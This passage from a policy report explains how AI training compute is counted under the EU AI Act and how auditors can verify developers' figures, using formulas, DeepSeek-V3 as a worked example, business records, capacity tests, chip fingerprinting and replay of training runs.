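| Parent models in distillation | Training the model whose outputs another model learns from | Whether the figure includes the cost of generating those outputs |
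| Auxiliary models | Training helpers such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training | Whether the helper's weights became part of the model |
| Recomputed activations | Intermediate results that software deletes to save memory and then calculates again | Whether the utilisation figure includes the repeated work |

These exclusions depend on what the developer did with the result. Red-teaming is purely diagnostic if the testers only write a report. If the developer also trains the model to resist the successful attacks, part of the red-teaming has contributed to the model, and the exclusion no longer clearly applies. Similarly, an exploratory run can be excluded if the staff only learned a better training method from it, but its compute counts if the developer continues training from its last checkpoint, because the model then builds on that run's weights.

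Developers may include this work but don't have to. Two companies that did exactly the same things could therefore report 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because one left out a reward model and the other didn't. One company could also give the low figure to the regulator and the high one to investors. Neither figure would be false, but an auditor would need an itemised list of what each includes to compare them.

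### Whether to count the teacher

Distillation causes the largest disagreement because the model being copied, usually called the teacher, can account for most of the compute. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), counts the teacher's compute toward a distilled model's total, but the annex excludes the teacher's training. It makes no difference whether the teacher is another model or an earlier version of the same one.

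The exclusion covers only the teacher's *training*. If the developer uses the teacher to write private training examples, the compute for writing them still counts toward the student's figure, as with any other synthetic data. Suppose training the teacher took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, writing the examples took 1 × 10²⁴ and training the student took 5 × 10²⁴. The student's cumulative compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the annex, and would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ if the teacher's training counted. If the developer had instead copied the teacher's weights and trained them further with the same 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have had to report 4.5 × 10²⁵.

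That gap is the best argument for counting the teacher's compute. The student's abilities come partly from the teacher, so leaving out the teacher's compute makes the student look less capable than it is. It also gives developers a reason to choose distillation over further training to stay below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* raises the broader concern that some uses of compute improve a model's performance but are missing from existing metrics. A regulator that uses compute to identify capable models would overlook some of them.

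There are also good reasons not to count a teacher's compute towards its student's total. A very small student can't acquire all of a large teacher's capabilities, but all of the teacher's compute would count towards its total, so its developer might face systemic-risk duties for a weak model. A company that distils a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used. Some teachers are already subject to the rules themselves. The Commission considers a model to be on the market even when a company uses it only internally, if that use is essential for a product or service the company sells to others. A teacher used only internally might therefore qualify, although the guidelines do not give distillation as an example.

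The guidelines also leave some doubt about student models whose teacher comes from the same provider. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it treats all of a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle. A student could arguably belong to its teacher's lifecycle even though its compute figure excludes the teacher. Until the Commission settles this, a register should list the teacher's identifier next to every student, so that an auditor can calculate the figure under either reading.

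### Other proposals on open resources and safety work

The Commission had few earlier rules to draw on. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are major technology companies, published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, who later proposed seven principles for counting compute, knew of no other openly available guidelines and noted that the Forum represents industry interests.

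The Forum sees compute as a temporary substitute for measuring capabilities directly, and suggests it could be one of several triggers for closer evaluation. How much the exclusions matter depends partly on what happens when a model crosses a threshold. If crossing it only leads to more tests, a developer that overcounts loses some time. In the EU, crossing it brings continuing legal duties unless the provider persuades the Commission that its model is an exception, so developers have more reason to argue over what to exclude.

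Casper and colleagues compared their principles with the Commission's consultation draft, which they read as counting teacher models. The final annex excludes teacher models, so that part of their comparison is out of date. Their treatment of open resources and safety work is still useful because it differs from the annex in ways that could change a developer's compute figure.

They would exempt open resources, except those the developer itself released within the past six months. The Commission exempts public synthetic data regardless of who made it or when it became public. It reasons that such data may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data, which is true for a company that collects text from the web, but not for the company that generated it. The developer that used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private synthetic text could publish the text shortly before training and reduce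 its cumulative figure from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁴. The six-month exception would prevent this unless the developer published the text more than six months ahead.

An exemption for open resources with a waiting period seems a reasonable compromise, though the six-month length is somewhat arbitrary. Counting all open resources would be simpler and would match the idea that compute indicates capability, since a model learns as much from free data as from paid data. But small companies would then have to find out how much compute went into datasets that strangers made years ago, and developers would have less reason to use and share open work.

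Casper and colleagues would also leave out compute used only for safety, so that a threshold doesn't penalize developers for making their models safer. A developer that has used 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model might use another 3 × 10²³ to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Under the annex, that would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵ and put the model over the threshold, because any compute that updates the weights counts, whatever its purpose. Evaluations and red-teaming are exempt as diagnostic work. Training a separate classifier probably doesn't count either, since it leaves the model's weights and capabilities unchanged.

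Much training has more than one purpose, and under a safety exemption the developer could call all of it safety work and subtract it. An auditor could test this by comparing the threshold calculation with the company's internal budgets, where GPU-hours subtracted as "safety only" should not also appear under product development. The Commission's broader rule avoids this dispute but creates an incentive to skip safety training near the threshold. That incentive is probably weak in most cases, because few models will finish within a few per cent of 10²⁵ FLOP.

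### Why cumulative figures cannot be added

When several models share a base model, as Models A and B did in the earlier example, each one's cumulative figure includes the base model's compute.

Consider a base model that took 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer makes three models from it: a chat model with a further 0.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a coding model with 0.5 × 10²⁵ and a research model with 1.0 × 10²⁵. Their cumulative figures are 2.2, 2.5 and 3.0 × 10²⁵, which add up to 7.7 × 10²⁵. The developer actually spent:

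2.0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 3.7 (× 10²⁵ FLOP)

The difference of 4.0 × 10²⁵ comes from counting the base model's compute two extra times. Including the base model's own entry as well would raise the sum to 9.7 × 10²⁵. The error grows with every new model, even one that needs little further training, so a developer that released ten lightly modified versions could appear to have used almost ten times as much compute as it did.

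The right figure depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | What to count | Answer (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the research model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold? | The base plus its own further training | 3.0 |
| How much compute did the whole family take? | The base once, plus all further training | 3.7 |
| If the base is from last year, how much did the developer use this year? | Further training only | 1.7 |
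| How much compute did the research model add? | Its own further training | 1.0 |

Splitting the base equally between the three models would correct the sum. Each would receive about 0.67 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the base, for totals of roughly 0.87, 1.17 and 1.67 × 10²⁵, which add up to 3.7 × 10²⁵. But the chat model would then appear to be below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, when its cumulative figure is more than twice that. A register therefore needs separate columns for cumulative compute and new compute, and only the new compute should be added up across models.

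If the same provider made the base and all three versions, the Commission might regard them as a single model, because it treats a provider's later work as part of the original model's lifecycle. The guidelines do not explain how to calculate one figure for a model that branches. How the compute is counted makes no difference here, because the base alone is above the threshold, but for a base of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP it could decide whether systemic-risk duties apply.

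### Models modified by another company

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases.

If a different company had made each of the three models in the example, the chat model's developer would have used 10% of the base model's compute, the coding model's developer 25% and the research model's developer 50%. Only the research model's developer would become a provider. It would also have to notify the Commission, because the Commission presumes that a heavily modified systemic-risk model still poses systemic risk. The 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the company itself used triggers this duty. The notification could therefore give that figure rather than the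 model's cumulative compute of 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an auditor should check which one it gives.

To apply the rule, the company must know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it doesn't know and can't estimate the amount, its limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't. This substitute can be much stricter than the normal limit, which would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the substitute, for an original model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could become a provider only because the original developer kept its compute secret.

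A chain of modifications is harder to judge. Suppose one company adds 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the base model's 2.0 × 10²⁵, an increase of 30%, and a second company adds 0.8 × 10²⁵ to the result. The second addition is 31% of the training compute of the model that the company received, but 40% of the base model's. The guidelines do not specify which of these is "the original model". If it is the model received, the two companies have increased the base model's training compute by 70% and neither company has become responsible for the result.

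The one-third rule applies only to companies that modify somebody else's model, so it also doesn't determine whether a developer's own model is new. A developer that retrained its old model with 40% more compute could not use the rule to claim credit for a new one. Under the Commission's reading of the lifecycle, it would still have the same model.

### The 30% error margin

Developers can estimate their compute either from their chips' running time and speed or from the size of the model and its training data. The estimate must be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because exact figures can be hard to obtain, particularly before training has finished.

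A reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore mean anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to:

9 × 10²⁴ × 1.3 = 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The reported figure is below the systemic-risk threshold, but the true figure may be above it. The same applies to any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Conversely, a model might be below the threshold even if its provider reported as much as 1.4 × 10²⁵.

The 30% margin allows for uncertainty, but it doesn't entitle a developer to subtract 30% from its best estimate. The AI Act's threshold applies to the compute actually used, so a company that believed it had used 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP could not properly report 9 × 10²⁴. An auditor can't tell from the final figure alone whether a developer has done this, but providers are expected to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and the auditor can check those for a pattern. Honest errors should go in both directions.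 If a developer chose the lowest plausible utilisation, the shortest running time and the narrowest reading of every exclusion, its estimate is probably too low, even if each choice is defensible by itself.

The 30% margin is also large enough that a developer could leave out a substantial training run, or count one twice, and still be within it. On a reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the margin is 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 47 times the compute that Engineering Group used to train EngGPT2. Rounding hides smaller differences. Providers report compute to the Commission to two significant figures, so 1.04 × 10²⁵ becomes 1.0 × 10²⁵.

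## Checking a compute figure against independent records

Once the rules define what a compute figure should include, an auditor can check whether the number is right. The easiest check is to calculate it once from the chips and once from the model, then compare the results. The auditor can then compare the figure with business records, ideally from companies other than the developer.

### Two formulas for one training run

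The European Commission gives a formula for each of its two ways of estimating compute. The hardware formula is:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second and *U* the utilisation. GPU-hours are *N* multiplied by *L*, with *L* converted to hours. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

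The architecture formula needs no information about chips:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and *D* is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

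This formula is for dense transformers, language models that use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its "experts", so *P* should include only the active parameters. *D* has to count repeated data each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, which makes about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting those 61 billion tokens only once would give less than a hundredth of that compute.

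### What agreement between the formulas shows

The two formulas use different inputs, so a mistake in one usually doesn't appear in the other. An auditor can set them equal and solve for utilisation:

*U* = (6 × *P* × *D*) ÷ (*N* × *L* × *H*)

Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization for large training runs. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a higher result means at least one input is wrong. A result of 5% suggests that the developer has included hours when the chips were idle or doing other work.

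However, the typical range is wide enough that large omissions can go unnoticed. If a run's true utilisation was 30%, the developer could leave out 40% of the GPU-hours and the implied utilisation would rise only to 50%.

The formulas can also share errors because the developer usually supplies all the inputs. For example, a training run missing from its records will be missing from both calculations. Differences in units can cause errors too, because some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two.

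Circular reasoning is the easiest problem to miss. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the model's operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula returns the original count, so the auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as a short test run on the same cluster.

### Both formulas applied to DeepSeek-V3

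DeepSeek-V3 is an old model by now, but its Chinese developer published enough to try both formulas. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The architecture formula gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

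At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s), the chips could have performed at most:

2,664,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The implied utilisation is 3.3 ÷ 9.5, or about 35%, which is well within the typical range. If someone had mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters, the architecture formula would have given 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The comparison would have exposed the mistake, because the implied utilisation would have been more than 600%.

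The 989 figure is the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for part of the arithmetic. The 35% utilisation would be about 17% if measured against the 8-bit peak. Both percentages describe the same work, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. But a developer that multiplied the 8-bit peak by 35% would report about twice the compute it had used.

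DeepSeek's engineers count about 250 billion FLOP per token in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. The simple formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. With attention included, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the utilisation is 39%, which matches the 38.94% the engineers measured. They also report 43.73%, which includes comparisons with later tokens that the model doesn't need. Including those comparisons would raise the total to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

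All three totals are defensible, but the highest is about 26% above the lowest. A developer that switched methods between annual reports could therefore appear to have increased its training compute by about a quarter without doing any more training.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, fairly close to the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for all stages of training. But the estimate starts from DeepSeek's published parameter count, so it tests whether the reported numbers are plausible and can't confirm them independently.

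### What the DeepSeek-V3 figures leave open

If the token count is right, the comparison makes it unlikely that DeepSeek left out most of the GPU-hours for this run, because the same model and data would have needed about 1.8 million even at 50% utilisation. DeepSeek released the weights, so anyone can count the parameters, but the weights don't show how many tokens were used in training. A developer that reported only half its tokens and half its GPU-hours would still show a utilisation of 35%.

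The GPU-hours may not come from a log either. According to the technical report, each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated the total from a typical speed, which would leave out any time lost to interruptions. The company says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, so the difference may be small, but only the logs could confirm that.

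DeepSeek calculated the widely quoted cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours, the total for all stages, by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The cost therefore isn't separate evidence of the compute used.

DeepSeek says its figures exclude earlier research and experiments. An auditor also can't use them to learn about failed runs or other models, including the R1-series models that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. The cluster had 2,048 chips, which could supply about 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year. The reported training would account for 16% of that, and the technical report doesn't cover what the chips did for the rest of the time.

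Reports on newer open models vary widely in how much detail they give. The EngGPT2 report includes every input for the hardware formula, but Islam and Zaman's audit found that such complete reporting is rare.

The simple comparison is also less complete for newer training methods. Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now rely heavily on other stages. For DeepSeek-V3, the stages that followed pre-training and the extension to longer texts took only 5,000 GPU-hours. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate many answers for each one it is trained on. Generating a token takes about 2 × *P* FLOP, and training on it takes another 6 × *P*. If the model generates ten answers of equal length and is trained on one, a calculation that covers only the training will miss 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%.

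Utilisation is also usually lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, as Zhao and colleagues explain. An auditor should therefore calculate the two stages separately, or a normal overall utilisation might look suspiciously low.

### Business records and who controls them

Outsiders' estimates of compute can be very inaccurate when they don't have access to records. Epoch AI calls an estimate "Confident" if it expects the true value to be within a factor of three, and "Speculative" if it could be off by a factor of about 31. The EU allows developers a 30% margin of error.

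Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that outsiders such as cloud companies could verify how much compute a developer used without revealing the developer's technical secrets. There was no standard way to measure training compute at the time, but they thought the exact method mattered little because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a rough filter, but less helpful to an auditor who has to decide whether a developer kept a promise or crossed a threshold by 10%.

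Five kinds of records could help check a compute figure. This is a proposal to apply ordinary auditing methods, since the DeepSeek comparison above used only published numbers.

| Record | Who usually controls it | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | The developer, sometimes the cloud company | Which job had which chips, and when | Deleted jobs, other clusters, chips that were assigned but idle |
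| Cloud invoice | The cloud company | The chip time a customer paid for | What the chips did, and any other supplier |
| Chip purchase record | The seller and the buyer | How many chips arrived, and when | Rented chips, and chips in storage or sold on |
| Electricity reading | The utility or data-centre operator | How much power the site used | Which customer or model used it |
| Checkpoint timestamps | The developer | How quickly a run progressed | Deleted runs, and dates changed by copying |

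Cloud companies are the most useful source because they need good records to bill their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that these companies could probably use billing data and basic data on hardware use to measure how much compute a job consumed, and perhaps to tell whether it was training a large model. Without access to the developer's code and data, the companies couldn't tell what data the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular evaluation.

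Some developers own their data centres or work exclusively with one cloud company. An invoice from a sister company is much weaker evidence than one from an unrelated supplier. The auditor also has to check that no supplier is missing, and can do this by searching the developer's bank payments for every company that sold it compute.

Electricity readings provide a rough check on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page for its dataset of computing clusters gives this formula:

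Power = chip's rated power × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

The system overhead factor of 1.82 covers the rest of the server and the network. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) covers cooling and other losses in the building, and averaged 1.14 at specialised AI data centres in 2023. A chip rated at 700 watts, such as Nvidia's H100, therefore needs up to about 1.45 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 145 megawatts, and a claim of 2.664 million GPU-hours should correspond to up to 3.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Chips often draw less than their rated power, so a somewhat lower reading isn't suspicious. But a site with a 70-megawatt connection could not run 100,000 such chips at full power.

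Checkpoint dates can reveal gaps in a training run. DeepSeek-V3 took about 20 seconds per training step on its cluster, so checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would be about five and a half hours apart. If two of them were three days apart, the auditor would ask how the 2,048 chips had been used during that time, which amounts to about 147,000 GPU-hours. Because the developer controls the checkpoint files, the auditor should compare their dates with someone else's records. Hardware attestation could make such records harder to fake.

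### Explaining the difference between an invoice and a claim

A developer's figure for training compute will almost never equal the number on an invoice, because customers pay for more chip time than they use for training. If a developer reports 8.0 million GPU-hours for training a model, and its only cloud company billed it for 10.0 million in the same period, reconciling the two figures means explaining all of the 2.0 million GPU-hour difference.

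| Item | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Billed by the cloud company | 10.0 |
| Reserved but idle | −0.7 |
| Answering customers' requests | −0.9 |
| Training other models | −0.6 |
| Left for this model | 7.8 |
| Reported for this model | 8.0 |
| Unexplained excess | 0.2 |

The auditor looks for the missing 0.2 million hours in the scheduler log. A job on 4,096 chips had crashed, and the developer had restarted it on the same chips under a new job number. The scheduler didn't close the old job for another 48 hours, so it recorded the same 4,096 × 48 = 196,608 GPU-hours under both job numbers. The developer hadn't lied, and an exact-identifier test in the claims register would not have detected the double count.

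The auditor should check the subtractions just as carefully. If the developer could describe hours as "idle" without evidence, it could make almost any figure match the independent records. Each subtraction needs its own record, such as the log of the system that answers customers.

### The capacity test

An auditor can sometimes show that claims are wrong without examining any individual job. A chip can't supply more than 24 GPU-hours a day, so 100,000 chips can supply at most:

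100,000 × 24 × 365 = 876 million GPU-hours a year

If the developer's claims for that year add up to 1.1 billion GPU-hours, at least 224 million of them, or 20%, can't have taken place on those chips in that year. The developer may have counted some hours twice, assigned them to the wrong year, used other hardware or invented them.

The 20% is a minimum because it assumes that every chip ran all year without a break. More realistic assumptions raise it:

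| Chips available | Maximum GPU-hours | Share of the 1.1 billion that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 all year, without interruption | 876 million | 20% |
| 100,000 all year, working 90% of the time | 788 million | 28% |
| 40,000 from 1 January, another 60,000 from 1 July | 615 million | 44% |

The test can't identify which claims are wrong. Passing it also doesn't rule out double counting, because 200 million duplicated hours would go unnoticed if the claims totalled 800 million. The test is more sensitive when the auditor applies it to one cluster for one week, because there is less unused capacity to hide duplicates. A test of this kind revealed the mismatch in EngGPT2's middle training stage.

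The company's figure and the independent record have to use the same unit. An hour on an H100 provides about three times as much peak computing as an hour on the older A100, so the auditor should compare each type of chip separately. Even chip counts can be ambiguous. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts one rack of Nvidia's NVL72 system as 72 GPUs. Each of those GPUs contains two large pieces of silicon, so a company that counted the pieces would report 144 for the same rack and appear to have twice the capacity.

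### Owners and tenants of the same chips

The capacity test also depends on whose chips the auditor includes. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of their computing capacity in 2026 from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Most of the chips they used are therefore also in another company's figures.

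More than two companies can count the same chips. *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, describes a cluster that a specialist cloud company buys, a larger cloud company leases and an AI developer uses. If the cluster has 50,000 chips, all three companies can truthfully report 50,000, and a regulator who added up their reports would count 150,000.

The reverse mistake is to credit a developer with everything its parent company owns. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Google's chips serve its cloud customers and other parts of the business as well as its AI developer, Google DeepMind. A capacity test based on all of Google's chips would greatly overstate the compute available to Google DeepMind and could miss a large amount of double counting.

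The simplest way to avoid double counting is to record a chip's owner and user separately and never add the two totals together. Epoch AI publishes a separate tracker for each and announced the newer one in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Air Street Press counts chips by owner or operator and doesn't count the tenants again. To check a claim about training, an auditor needs the user's figure and the lease dates. If one developer rents a 50,000-chip cluster through June and another rents it from July, both can say they had 50,000 chips that year, but each had only about half of the cluster's GPU-hours for the year.

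### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

Companies often announce chips long before they can use them. A developer might announce a site for 300,000 chips, sign a contract for 120,000, receive 60,000 and have 45,000 running by the end of the year. All four numbers could appear in its publications, but only running chips can supply GPU-hours, and only from the day they started. If the auditor used the announced number in the capacity test, the developer could claim more than six times the GPU-hours its chips could have supplied and still pass.

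The same chips can also count towards several milestones. A regulator who credited the developer with new capacity at a site's announcement, signing and opening would count that site three times. Air Street Press separates deployed chips from those that companies are still installing or have only announced. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* explains that the dataset includes planned clusters but labels them "Planned".

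A list can also count chips twice when a cluster expands. If a cluster grows from 50,000 chips to 100,000 and each phase has its own row, the rows add up to 150,000. Epoch AI links the phases of a cluster to each other, and flags an entry as a possible duplicate if it sees more than a 20% chance that the entry repeats another.

Developers increasingly describe their capacity in gigawatts, which makes the stages harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number in 2027. By the power formula above, 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100 chips, but fewer of the newer chips, which each need more power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* makes this conversion by assuming the mix of chips that Nvidia sold over time. An auditor could replace that assumption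 with delivery records and the date each group of chips ran its first job.

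## Verifying chips and training runs directly

Some developers control nearly all of the business records that could confirm their compute figures. If an auditor can't trust those records, the evidence has to come from the chips and training runs themselves.

Most research on verifying chips and training runs directly concerns treaties between rival states, where a government and its companies might cheat together. A regulator auditing a domestic company usually faces a weaker opponent, so many audits won't need these methods.

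### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. The verifier checks that declared uses of AI chips are accurately reported and follow the rules, and then checks that there are no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. "Large" means work that would occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, so small duplicates could easily escape detection.

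Double counting can hide a training run that the developer didn't report, even when the duplicate looks like a harmless exaggeration. Suppose a cluster supplied 10 million GPU-hours, and the developer used 6 million for a declared run and 4 million for a secret one. If it declares only the 6 million, the auditor will ask about the rest. If it also declares 4 million of those hours again under another name, the declared total matches what the cluster supplied. Baker and colleagues describe this tactic, and suggest that verifiers look for exact and approximate duplicates and require them to be rare.

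### Six layers of verification

The same paper proposes six largely independent "layers" of verification, any of which could in principle do both jobs. The last column of this table is an inference about double counting.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Use against double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of each job | Each job would have one certificate, which could include its GPU-hours |
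| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The recordings could show whether a second run took place |
| Analog sensors | Separate devices measure power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | The chips may have done too little work to support every claim |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Staff may know that two entries describe one run |
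| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may give inconsistent accounts of a run that never happened |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information, with or without cooperation | Mainly useful for finding hidden data centres |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Security features in chips would give the most detailed evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed "guarantee processor" that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with an AI chip and track the chip's operations in a way that prevents double counting. But it calls counting operations in hardware the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal.

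The verifier would also have to trust chips that somebody else designed and made. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. If existing AI chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they are fairly well suited to detecting double counting. A large training run keeps engineers busy for months, so if a developer claims two in one spring, the auditor can ask who worked on each. The reliability of the answers depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are to the company.

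### Counting every chip at once

Nuclear inspectors visit several sites at once so that nobody can show them the same material twice. An auditor could do the same with chips if each had an identity that the operator couldn't copy. A serial number isn't enough, because an operator could relabel the chip or alter the software that reports the number.

Small physical differences between chips may provide a better way to identify them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of its memory, and found that the pattern was a stable fingerprint. A customer can run the test on a rented chip without special access or the manufacturer's help. Alpay and Alpay designed the test for customers who don't trust their cloud company. In an audit, the customer may be the suspect, so the auditor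 would have to run it.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recording each chip's fingerprint before sale. Trusted servers would later send the chip a challenge, check the fingerprint in its answer and estimate its location from the response time. An auditor could combine these ideas into a simultaneous count:

1. Every developer and cloud company submits a list of its chips, and the auditor obtains the fingerprints recorded before sale.
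2. At a time nobody knows in advance, the auditor sends every listed chip a different random task that is large enough to occupy the whole chip.
3. Each chip returns its answer and its fingerprint before a deadline.
4. The auditor counts the different fingerprints and flags any that appear under two entries.

Suppose one developer lists 10,000 chips and another lists 8,000. If the auditor receives responses for all 18,000 entries but finds only 16,500 different fingerprints, 1,500 entries are repeats. If the auditor had checked the developers on different days, they could have said that the chips changed hands in between. Giving each chip a large task makes it harder for one chip to respond for two entries, provided the deadline is too short to complete both tasks.

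The auditor could also test the chips' memory. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can't hold two different 80-gigabyte blocks at once. It could fetch the missing data from another server, but that takes one or two microseconds, compared with at most 0.2 microseconds from its own server's memory. Filling the memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of using these delays to tell two servers apart over a network.

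Fingerprints also have to be extremely distinctive. Among 100,000 chips, even a one-in-a-million chance of a false match per pair would produce about 5,000 false duplicates. Chips sold before registration began have no trusted fingerprint to compare with. Nobody appears to have published a test of the full simultaneous count. Even a perfect count would show only who had which chips at one moment, not how they used them during the year.

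### Replaying parts of a training run

An auditor can test whether a training run took place by repeating small parts of it. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as "proof-of-learning". In 2023, Choi and colleagues added tests for forged records, such as checking whether a checkpoint has memorised the data the model supposedly saw most recently.

The developer first saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the other information the training software needs to resume from them. It hashes each one and combines the hashes into a single short code called a Merkle root. It then sends the root to the auditor to commit to the files without revealing them. If the developer later changes any file, the files will no longer match the root.

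In *SciCheck* (2026), the verifier draws random segments of the run after this commitment, using a number generated only then. If the developer knew the segments in advance, it could train honestly on those and invent the rest. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, repeats the training steps on the committed data and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The two results may differ slightly because chips don't always round numbers in the same way. *SciCheck* therefore measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) compares the gradients (the directions in which training would adjust the weights next) at the two end points. Baker and colleagues report that the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating in some earlier experiments, but that researchers had done only limited testing of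 the defences. No error rates appear to be public for replaying a run on the scale of the largest models.

The compute needed to replay segments depends on their length. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took roughly 234,000 steps. If DeepSeek had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, there would have been 234 segments. Replaying 59 of them, which is enough to have at least a 95% chance of noticing if 5% were false, would have taken 25% of the original compute. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, replaying 59 segments would have taken only 2.5%, but DeepSeek would have had to store ten times as many checkpoints. At an assumed 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint would be about 8 terabytes, so storage would rise from 1.9 to 19 petabytes.

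*SciCheck* saves storage by letting the developer delete most checkpoints after each pass through the training data. This helps less with large language models, which are often trained on most of their data only about once. An auditor could instead ask for a commitment every day, draw that day's sample and let the developer delete the rest.

Shorter segments also make a spliced run harder to detect. A developer could join parts of two genuine runs and present them as one, and only the segment containing the join would be false. A sample of 59 segments has a 25% chance of including that segment if there are 234 in total, but only 2.5% if there are 2,340. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment. For example, an auditor could check all the checkpoints for a sudden jump in the weights.

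### Finding duplicate runs among the commitments

Replay alone doesn't expose double counting, because a genuine run registered under two names will pass both times. The auditor also has to compare the hashes of individual checkpoints across all the runs. Comparing only the Merkle roots isn't enough, because adding one checkpoint to an old run changes the root but not the hashes of the old checkpoints.

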